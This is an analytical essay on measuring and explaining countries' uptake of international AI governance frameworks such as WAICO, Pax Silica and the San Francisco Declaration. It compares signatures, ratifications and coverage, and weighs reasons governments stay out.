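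A useful prediction also needs a date, because a government that hasn't joined after a year may still be negotiating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that governments bargain over a deal before they have to enforce it. If they care a lot about the future, the deal is easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for a long time.

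### Whether demanding treaties attract fewer countries

If governments weigh a treaty's requirements against its benefits in roughly this way, treaties that require more should have fewer members unless they also offer more. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They recorded each one's features from its text and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. Their statistical model accounted for older treaties having had more time to attract members.

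| Feature of the treaty | Difference in the number of ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| Deals with a global rather than a domestic public good | 45% fewer |

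These results fit the simple calculation fairly well. Numerical targets raise c, and assistance raises s. The lower figure for global public goods is what free riding would produce. Assistance also made the most difference among the poorest countries. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on world trade rules, notes that the few other comparisons of this kind also found little sign that deeper agreements have fewer members.

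The 648% figure almost certainly overstates the effect aid would have on a new treaty. Negotiators tend to offer assistance when they need many poor countries to join, so aid may partly be a sign that a treaty was already aiming for wide membership. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but couldn't correct for it.

The finding on monitoring and enforcement needs even more caution, because these provisions may be too weak in most environmental treaties for governments to fear them. The finding doesn't show that the United States or China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. Negotiators may also have dropped the hardest obligations, or whole subjects, before a treaty was ready to ratify, so the data probably understate how much demanding terms deter countries.

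Treaties with unanimous voting did not attract more members. This is mild evidence against the suspicion term, because a government that distrusts its partners should prefer a treaty in which it can veto decisions. But governments may have less to fear from a whaling commission than from whoever supplies their ministries' AI models, so the result may not apply to AI frameworks.

A treaty can also be deeper for some members than for others. The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets only for listed countries, so others could ratify it without one. The paper on trade rules cites an argument by Michael Gilligan that the trade-off between depth and membership disappears when members can set their policies at different levels. An AI treaty could likewise put its strictest rules on the few countries with frontier developers, and many others might then join.

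The statistical model has a mixed record of predicting ratifications for the treaties that Bernauer and colleagues used to build it. It predicts 56 for the Convention on the High Seas, which had 59, and 28 for the whaling convention, which had 32. But it predicts only 118 for the UN climate convention, which had 170, and 64 for Kyoto, which had 109. A forecast for an AI treaty could easily be wrong by as much, since such a treaty would resemble the data less than any of these do.

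## Counting who has joined and what they have agreed to do

Before predicting that Kenya will join a framework, an analyst has to decide what would count as joining. Kenya could send a diplomat to a meeting, or it could pass a new law and let foreigners check that its companies obey it. Uptake has seven steps, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Attending: the government sends a delegation, which commits it to nothing.
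2. Endorsing: a leader or minister publicly supports a statement, and would be embarrassed to contradict it later.
3. Signing: a representative signs an agreed text. If the text is a treaty, the country must not undermine its purpose, but most of the obligations don't bind it yet.
4. Ratifying: the government formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in parliament.
5. Paying: money reaches the framework's budget or projects.
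6. Changing law or practice: a ministry, regulator or company does something differently.
7. Accepting checks: outsiders can verify the change, and the government can't choose what they see.

Countries don't always take these steps in order. For example, a government can copy a framework's rules into its own law without signing anything. Political declarations, unlike treaties, have no ratification stage, so signing one is the most a government can formally do.

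The University of Oregon's database of environmental treaties separates countries that have only signed a treaty from those that have also ratified it, and counts a country as a member only once the treaty has entered into force for it. Announcements about AI frameworks are usually much less precise about each country's status.

### How far signatures run ahead of ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists signatories alphabetically, with eleven between Albania and Liechtenstein. Of these, Andorra, the EU, Georgia, Iceland and Israel signed on the first day. When Albania signed in June 2026, the EU was the only one of the eleven that had ratified the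 convention, which it did 20 months after signing.

The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

The EU is the only one of the eleven signatories to have ratified, so the ratification rate is 9% by number of signatories and about 70% by population. The EU acts for 27 countries with about 450 million people, while the other ten signatories have about 186 million in total. Neither rate measures how much change ratification required. The EU already had its own AI Act, so it may have needed to change less than Albania would.

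WAICO has a similar gap. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to Xinhua. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify. Russia followed on 18 November. Two of the 38 signatories, or 5%, are therefore known to have ratified. By the Oregon database's definitions, the other 36 are still signers.

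### Where the published totals disagree

The number of WAICO signatories has grown since the launch. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) counted 29 countries on 16 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day. This cluster suggests a deadline, perhaps for founding-member status. Only one more country signed in the following fourteen weeks, and the foreign ministry gave the new total without naming the country.

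The co-chairs' summary of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports representatives from more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Neither account explains the difference. The EU may have counted everyone who came, including company staff and campaigners from countries that sent no delegation. Its account also covers a week with two other large events, so its total may include some of their participants. The figure of 163 is better for counting governments. More than 60 ministers came, which suggests that at most about two delegations in five included one.

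Leaders or ministers of 20 countries endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at its launch, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, probably by counting Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed. The Call remains open to other leaders, and the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland dates from the launch on 21 September, so it may not include later signatories.

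The San Francisco Declaration has ten signatories. A photo caption in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) names Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The Russian state agency Sputnik lists the same ten, citing the US State Department. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and the critical commentary in Science and Technology Daily also give a total of ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gave nine, but it named none of the eight partners and appeared before the fuller reports.

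The signatories of the Paris Declaration are easier to count, because the text published by the Government of the Netherlands names them all. The nine governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

The most widely endorsed text came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By 21 February, two international organisations and 86 countries, including the United States, China and India, had endorsed the summit's declaration. It contains voluntary initiatives rather than binding commitments.

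### Four measures of coverage

The table below compares the six frameworks. Population shares use UN estimates for 2025. Computing shares use the UN panel's rough figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. That leaves 10% for all other countries combined, so some entries are ranges.

| Framework and date of count | Highest step reached | UN members (of 193) | World population | AI computing power | Regional spread |
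|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, 21 February 2026 | 86 countries endorsed | 45% | At least 39% | At least 90% | Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe |
| UN Global Dialogue, 6–7 July 2026 | 163 delegations attended | 84% | Depends on who was absent | Depends on who was absent | Open to every UN member |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries endorsed | 10% | 6% | At most 10% | Europe 11, Asia 5, Africa 2, North America 1, Oceania 1 |
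| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies signed | 5% | 4% | At most 10% | Europe 5, Asia 2, Africa 1, North America 1 |
| San Francisco Declaration, 16 November 2026 | 10 governments signed | 5% | 26% | 75–85% | Asia 7, Europe 1, North America 1, Oceania 1 |
| WAICO, 18 November 2026 | 38 countries signed, of which 2 ratified | 20% | 40% | 15–25% | Asia 16, Africa 13, Latin America and the Caribbean 5, Europe 3, unnamed 1 |

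WAICO's row shows how the calculations work. Its 38 signatories are 19.7% of the 193 UN members (38 / 193). SESEC lists the first 37 by region, counting Russia in Asia. In millions of people, China has 1,416, the other 15 Asian signatories 1,077, the 13 African ones 552, the five in Latin America and the Caribbean 259, and the three European ones 20. The total is 3,324 million, and the world has about 8,232 million people:

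3,324 / 8,232 = 40.4%

The unnamed 38th country is unlikely to change this share much, since even Nigeria would add only about three percentage points. The Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, nearly half the world's population, is therefore too high. WAICO's members have at least 15% of computing power, which is China's share alone. They could have as much as 25% only if the other members owned every large AI supercomputer outside the United States and China, so the share is probably close to 15%.

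The ranking depends heavily on the measure. WAICO has almost four times as many signatories as the San Francisco Declaration and covers about 50% more people, but the San Francisco group has at least three times as much computing power. An assessor might start with WAICO's list to see who will train the world's civil servants, but the San Francisco list matters more for a rule about advanced chips.

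One or two very large countries can also dominate a population share. China accounts for 43% of the people in WAICO's known signatories, and India for 69% of those in the San Francisco group. Sponsors can hardly refuse to join their own frameworks, so a count without them better reflects how many people live in the countries they attracted. Without China, WAICO's 36 other known signatories cover 23% of the world's population. Without the United States, the nine other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration cover 21%.

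Counting by country understates the Paris Declaration's reach into the AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it but the United States did not, so the table leaves out the American computers on which those companies train their models. Counting companies overstates its reach, because the nine signatories are not equally important for frontier safety. Hugging Face is best known for hosting other developers' models, and Synthesia makes software for producing videos. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are absent. The most useful figure would be the share of each year's new frontier models that come from signatories, which an assessor could start recording now.

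### Countries on more than one list

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed WAICO's agreement in July and endorsed the Call for Control in September. Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. The European Commission signed Pax Silica's main declaration on behalf of the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and its president endorsed the Call in September.

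There is little sign that WAICO members avoided the Call. Its list includes three of WAICO's 37 known signatories, and 20 countries drawn at random from the UN's 193 members would include 3.8 on average (20 × 37 / 193).

Pax Silica looks more separate from WAICO. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 countries in the group, as well as the EU. If countries joined at random, we would again expect nearly four of the 20 to be WAICO members, but only Kazakhstan is. The San Francisco Declaration and WAICO share no members, though two random lists of those sizes would share no names about one time in nine. Governments don't join at random, so these figures only help judge whether an overlap is large or small.

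Countries can join more than one framework, but this does not rule out rival blocs. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Call, so Kenya did not have to choose between them when it signed. Kazakhstan has not publicly had to choose between incompatible requirements from Pax Silica and WAICO. If WAICO adopted a technical standard that American export rules made hard to follow, Kazakhstan's choice of equipment would be better evidence about the blocs than its three signatures are.

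The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. This is evidence that the split between them isn't complete, but it is weak because endorsing a voluntary text required little of them.

### Common errors

Attendance is easy to mistake for support. António Guterres and representatives of countries that did not sign attended WAICO's signing ceremony, but attending did not make those countries members. The 163 delegations at the Global Dialogue in Geneva may likewise have gone to support UN rules on AI, to argue against them, or to meet potential investors.

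A long list can also distract readers from who is missing. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call for Control. Britain, France and Japan then signed the Paris Declaration, which cites the Call, so absence from one list doesn't prove opposition to the idea. The 24 countries that signed at least one of the two texts have only 9% of the world's people and at most 10% of its computing power. The San Francisco Declaration is missing the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, where factories make most of those chips. A count out of the 193 UN members wouldn't show that Taiwan is missing, because Taiwan is not a member.

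Comparing a treaty's signatories with a statement's endorsers is misleading too. The New Delhi declaration has more than twice as many countries as WAICO, but endorsing it requires no membership fees or ratification. WAICO's two ratifications should be compared with those of another treaty of similar age and depth of commitment.

Sponsors and critics can also choose among several true totals. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by August Pax Silica's main declaration had 25 signatories, up from seven at its launch, while 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Only ten governments signed the San Francisco text. Sponsors could therefore call Pax Silica a group of 35, and critics could call it a group of ten. The ten are the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so few of the countries that joined later have signed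 the newest text.

The European Union causes a similar problem. If Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's endorsement of the Call counted for every EU member, the Call's total would rise from 20 countries to 39, and their share of the world's population from 6% to about 9%. But one of the extra 19 would be France, whose own leader had not endorsed it. Her endorsement doesn't commit the EU's 27 governments. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention is different because it creates legal obligations for the EU.

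## Finding out why countries stayed out

Thailand is on neither Pax Silica's published list of members nor WAICO's. Its absence doesn't by itself show that it distrusts American or Chinese motives, because governments stay out of frameworks for many reasons unrelated to whose interests the frameworks serve.

The table compares the suspicion that a framework is self-serving with seven other explanations. An analyst can tell them apart because they predict different things.

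| Explanation | Who stays out, and when | What they say | What they join instead | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework looks self-serving | The sponsor's rivals, and countries afraid of depending on it, from the start | They object to the host, the voting rule or the sponsor's companies | A similar framework with another sponsor | More control for members |
| Disbelief in the risk | Governments that expect AI to do little harm, until a serious accident | The danger is exaggerated | Frameworks for trade and growth | An accident, or evidence from their own experts |
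| Objection to any outside rules | Countries with large AI industries or strong views on sovereignty, whoever the sponsor is | The framework oversteps its authority | Two-country deals and voluntary groups | A text that gives outsiders no authority |
| Lack of staff or money | Small and poor countries, across many unrelated frameworks | Often nothing | Whatever costs least | Lower fees, travel money, technical help |
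| An existing framework does the job | Members of the older framework | The new one duplicates work | Nothing new | A task that the older framework can't do |
| Pressure from a major power | Countries that rely on it for trade or defence, soon after a threat | Vague reasons, or the major power's own | The major power's framework | Protection or compensation |
| Domestic politics | Countries with an election, protests or a hostile parliament, sometimes after signing | The timing is wrong | Nothing until the dispute ends | A new government, or a concession to the objectors |
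| Waiting to see | Countries that would find it hard to leave, until the terms are clear | They praise the aims and ask for details | Observer seats | Published terms, or a deadline |

The last column is the most useful, because somebody can make the change and see whether the government joins. Government statements are weaker evidence, because a polite refusal such as "We need more time to study the text" fits any of the eight explanations.

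A lack of staff may not show until after a country has joined. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, write that Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Malaysia still signed WAICO's agreement, since signing takes only one representative and little time. The shortage is more likely to show later, when Malaysia has to find people for working groups.

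An existing framework doesn't always keep countries away from a new one. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the older Global Partnership on AI. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed WAICO's agreement even though they already belonged to the partnership.

### How to check an explanation

Delegates at the UN often explain their votes on the record. These statements are a good place to start, but delegates choose their words for an audience, so an analyst should check them against what the government did next.

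If a text is revised to address a country's complaint, the country's response can show whether the complaint was sincere. In the 1980s the United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules on deep-sea mining. After governments rewrote those rules in 1994, Germany and Britain joined, which suggests that their complaints were sincere. The United States signed the new rules but the Senate never approved them, so by then the main obstacle was domestic politics.

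Interviews work best with former officials from more than one ministry. "What text would you have signed?" is a better question than "Why did you refuse?", because an analyst can compare the answer with texts the government signed later.

Analysts can also compare similar countries that chose differently. Brazil, India and South Africa are large democracies that belong to the BRICS group with China. Brazil and South Africa were among WAICO's founders, but India was not. Any state can join, according to SESEC, so India's absence looks like a decision, and Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* describes it as one. A wish for a bigger say in AI rules can't explain the difference, because all three countries share it.

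India differs from the other two in at least three ways: it has a disputed border with China, it belongs to Pax Silica, and it wants to lead developing countries on AI. But Vietnam signed WAICO's agreement despite its own territorial dispute with China, and Kazakhstan signed despite belonging to Pax Silica, so neither factor alone is enough to keep a country out. India's ambition to lead may have mattered more, or the three factors may have mattered in combination. Interviews in New Delhi would be the obvious next step.

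### The vote on the UN scientific panel

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States insisted on a recorded vote for the panel, although at the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American to a UN oversight unit without a vote.

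The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports the American delegate's main argument, that the panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, adds that the United States would not give up authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, thought the choice of experts had not been transparent, and preferred to work with "like-minded nations".

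The complaint about transparency was probably not decisive, because the United States also objected to the Global Dialogue, which has no experts to select. Secretary-General Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, and the UN could answer the complaint by publishing how they did it. Fear of authoritarian influence is a little more plausible, though the panel has as many American members as Chinese ones. The objection to outside rules fits the US position best. The panel can't make rules, so the United States seems to object even to UN work that could lead to them.

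Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, and said his links to Russian state institutions might create a conflict of interest. Ukraine also joined a statement by the European Union and other countries that welcomed the panel. A researcher who scored each abstention as half a vote against the panel would misrepresent Ukraine's position.

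Uruguay's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries. The delegate recalled the group's long-standing call for frameworks that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries", and regretted that anyone had called a vote. The speech shows that fairness matters to these governments, at least as a public demand, but not that they would have refused an unfair panel.

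The UN's account gives no reason for Tunisia's or Paraguay's position. Paraguay voted against a panel that its own group, the Group of 77, had just supported. It is one of the few countries that recognise Taiwan, and it has close ties to the United States. Loyalty to the United States could explain the vote, and an analyst could check this by looking at how Paraguay votes on other subjects when the United States has little support from other countries.

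Only 121 of the 193 member states voted or abstained. The other 72 are the largest group that did not vote in favor, and they are easy to overlook. Some delegations may have had nobody free to attend. Others may have been unable to vote, because a country that owes the UN two years of contributions normally loses its vote in the Assembly. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. Counting the 72 as opponents would be premature without knowing which countries they were and why they did not take part.

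### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. Basu takes the speech to mean that the American priority was to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) describes the speech more mildly, as accepting guardrails while avoiding any commitment to make algorithms transparent. Basu's reading would fit better with disbelief in the risk, and Tran's with an objection to outside rules. A year later, the United States endorsed the voluntary declaration from the New Delhi summit, so it did not refuse every international text.

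Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite of Vance's warning against regulation. The government said the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with the harder questions about national security, so Britain wanted more from the text. You can't see this difference by just counting the two refusals.

Some observers suspected that Britain stayed out in 2025 to please Washington, which the government denied. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 provides a test, because it is much more specific than the 2025 statement and covers cyberattacks and weapons. Britain should have preferred this text if its stated reason was sincere, but stayed out again if it was following Washington. Britain signed and the United States did not. British policy could have changed in the meantime, but this is fairly good evidence that the government meant what it said in 2025. The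 government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the week of the 2025 summit, which suggests that its concern about national security was more than an excuse.

### What Trump rejected in Shenzhen

President Trump addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called AI "SI", for superintelligence, a term that he and Xi had agreed to use in September, according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He said SI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Disbelief in the risk can therefore explain at most part of what he said next.

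Reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed at APEC. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) uses a pool report in which he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist regulation" instead. The difference matters because a president who opposes all robust regulation should also reject strict American rules and a strict deal with Beijing, while one who opposes only globalist regulation might accept both.

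His government's conduct fits "globalist" better. It had held up the release of an American model that summer and agreed in September to open a safety channel with China. On the day of the speech, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails". An analyst should still check the recording before basing a forecast about American policy on what a reporter heard in a crowded hall.

In his conversation with Trump, Xi asked for coordination rather than global rules, although in Shanghai in July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China's foreign ministry reported that he called on the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but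 that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Xi's speech to the APEC leaders focused mostly on growth and data, and he offered $20 million to support cooperation within the group.

So the two leaders were closer in private than headlines about a clash suggest, though neither had accepted anything demanding. Trump also didn't reject a particular framework in Shenzhen. APEC works by consensus and voluntary commitments, and a leader's speech there binds nobody. The speech is good evidence that Washington would refuse a global regulator, but much weaker evidence about whether it would sign a narrow agreement with Beijing on, for example, reporting serious incidents.

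### How WAICO got its members

On 21 May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. Eight weeks later, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO.

The simplest explanation is that in May there was nothing to sign. Basu wrote that WAICO's functions and operations remained unclear. A government that likes an idea may still wait for the text before committing, so the lack of public support was weak evidence that developing countries distrusted China. Basu also mentioned a better clue to their views, a UN group on AI capacity-building that China and Zambia chair together. Its eighty members, which include some UN bodies, had already shown interest in the kind of help WAICO offers. Zambia became one of WAICO's founders.

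American policy may have helped persuade governments to sign. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to American nationals. It later lifted the order, but Wong and colleagues argue that the episode showed how easily Washington could cut off other countries. The timing fits, but governments usually need months to negotiate a treaty and get approval to sign it. The order is therefore more likely to have persuaded a few undecided governments than to have won over all 28 in a few weeks. The dates of cabinet approval would show how many governments decided after the order.

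Xi's offer of 5,000 training places came the day after the ceremony. Diplomats may have heard about it earlier, but the public promise can only have influenced the countries that signed later.

Two founders of WAICO gave reasons for joining. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that an Indonesian deputy minister spoke of "equitable technology transfer" and a Russian deputy prime minister hoped to promote Russian AI abroad. Russia evidently saw WAICO as a place to pursue its own interests, so it had little reason to mind if China did the same.

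The eight countries that signed at the end of July seem to have hurried to meet a deadline. According to Fudan University's account, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six used diplomats already posted to Beijing. The acting head of Vietnam's embassy signed on its behalf. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the 38th and latest member had joined by mid-August.

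The explanation that countries were waiting to see holds up best under this test, because it accounts for the silence in May, the signatures in July and the rush at the end of that month. Many of the members may also object to outside rules, since WAICO imposes so few that joining it doesn't rule this out. The idea that developing countries in general would stay away because China was the sponsor holds up poorly. But the Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so most developing countries are still outside WAICO, and distrust of China may well explain some of those absences.

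American pressure can't explain the slowdown in August. Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity. By then the rush had been over for two weeks, and the letter was still unsent later in August. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes the draft as saying that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The letter also didn't apply to countries outside that group, such as South Africa, which had not signed the American statement, according to TechCentral.

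The letter could still help test for pressure later. If Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, received such a letter and left WAICO soon afterward, and WAICO's terms had not changed, pressure would be the likely reason.

### Hedging

Hedging means joining or dealing with rival groups at the same time, or delaying a choice between them, to avoid depending on any one of them. A government may hedge even if it expects to gain from joining.

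Suppose a government thinks a framework is equally likely to turn out well or badly. It would gain 4 units if the framework turned out well and lose 3 if it turned out badly, because it would have rebuilt its systems around the sponsor's technology. Joining now is worth 0.5 on average (half of 4, minus half of 3). If the government waits a year, it will know which outcome to expect and can join only in the good case. Missing a year would reduce its gain in that case from 4 to 3.5, so waiting is worth 1.75 on average (half of 3.5) and the government chooses to wait.

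If leaving were easy, the bad outcome might mean a loss of only 0.2. Joining now would then be worth 1.9, and the government would sign at once. This may help explain why WAICO, which members can leave with a year's notice, attracted signatures so quickly.

Tran applies this reasoning to "technological swing states", middle powers with both technical ability and room to manoeuvre between the United States and China. The study describes three strategies, with one country as the main example of each:

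- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally. When Washington restricted chip equipment, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories, which gave the companies time to adjust.
- Singapore chooses partners subject by subject. It works with the United States, China and the EU on different things, and offers audits and certificates that companies from any bloc can use.
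- India tries to change what the argument is about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it shifted attention from security towards development.

All three countries belong to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, and none is known to have joined WAICO. Their hedging shows up in trade, licences and contracts, so an analyst who looked only at membership would miss it and put all three in the American camp.

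The theory is also hard to refute, because joining both groups, joining neither, and joining one while trading with the other can all count as hedging. Tran doesn't claim that the three governments chose these strategies deliberately, and accepts that three cases are only a start. An analyst who suspects hedging should therefore say in advance what the country will do if someone forces it to choose. A hedger is likely to ask for exemptions and delay, while a committed ally is likely to comply quickly.

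Southeast Asia is a good region to study. Of the eleven members of the regional group ASEAN, seven have signed WAICO's agreement and two, Singapore and the Philippines, have joined Pax Silica. Thailand and Timor-Leste appear on neither list. Malaysia and Indonesia have signed WAICO's agreement but have not joined Pax Silica, though Wong and colleagues write that both have stayed "out of the fray".

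The hedging is clearer in what these countries buy and build. Malaysia's former trade minister said that neutrality includes getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Indonesia signed WAICO's agreement, and a data centre on its island of Batam is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia chips in early 2027. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

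### Whether the sponsor's name changes the verdict

The same proposal can look fair or unfair depending on who makes it. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, varying only who had supposedly proposed it. When they named President Reagan, 90% of people thought the plan was even-handed or good for the United States. The share was 80% when they credited unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they named the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

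A sponsor's name can therefore make a framework look self-serving even if its terms are fair. The effect may be smaller for AI frameworks, because few countries see the United States or China the way Americans saw the Soviet Union, and because ministers have lawyers who read the terms.

The terms of an agreement also matter to the public. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked 8,500 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements with randomly varied features. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries and divided the costs according to familiar principles of fairness. But all four countries are rich democracies, and governments sometimes sign agreements that their voters dislike.

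Evidence from Southeast Asia is more recent but harder to interpret. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* cites a 2026 survey by the ISEAS research institute in Singapore. In the Philippines, 76.8% of respondents said they would side with the United States over China if they had to choose, and 55.0% expected relations with China to get worse over the next three years. The Philippines then joined Pax Silica, as one would expect if the sponsor's identity mattered. But the Philippines is an American treaty ally, so the survey can't be used to separate trust in the sponsor from military dependence. It also had no questions about fairness. Wide support for the United States doesn't mean that everyone likes its frameworks, and protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila in August.

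Researchers could test this directly for AI. They could show the same two-page framework to officials, business people and academics in countries such as Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil, and randomly attribute it to the United States, China or the UN. With about 390 people per sponsor, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60%. Half of each group could see a version with equal votes and half a version that gives the sponsor a veto, though measuring the veto's effect separately for each sponsor would take roughly twice as many people. If naming China or the United States sharply reduced support but adding the veto barely changed it, sponsors would gain more from finding a neutral host than from rewriting the voting rule.

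## Choosing terms that more countries will accept

To attract more members, a sponsor usually has to weaken a duty or pay for a benefit. Before doing either, it should work out which countries the framework needs, which depends on the danger the framework is meant to address.

| Danger | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| An AI system starts a fight between American and Chinese forces | The United States and China |
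| Developers skip safety tests to win the race for stronger models | The United States and China at first, then any country whose developers catch up |
| A developer moves a restricted training run abroad | Every country with enough computing power, and the exporters of advanced chips |
| Criminals misuse a model that they have downloaded | Almost every country, since the criminals and their rented servers could be anywhere |

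A limit on training that only the United States and China accepted would cover most frontier AI development for a while. Suppose developers elsewhere have a tenth of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, and better methods cut the amount needed by two-thirds each year. After two years the requirement would fall to 11% of the original, and those developers could meet it about five weeks later. These figures are invented, but they show why a two-country limit would need more members fairly soon.

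### Starting with two countries

The United States and China have been trying the two-country approach since May 2026. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that they signed nothing on AI at that month's summit and that President Trump described the subject as "standard guardrails". China's foreign ministry said the following week that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

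Trump seemed to want even less in September. Before his meeting with President Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the summit, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. Two days later, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gives the channel and the dialogue about a sentence each. Wu reported that the Chinese statement was one page long and light on details.

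Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had larger hopes for November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump's "minimum guardrails" and Bessent's announcement about military AI followed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour and also dealt with trade. This may help explain why nobody defined "minimum".

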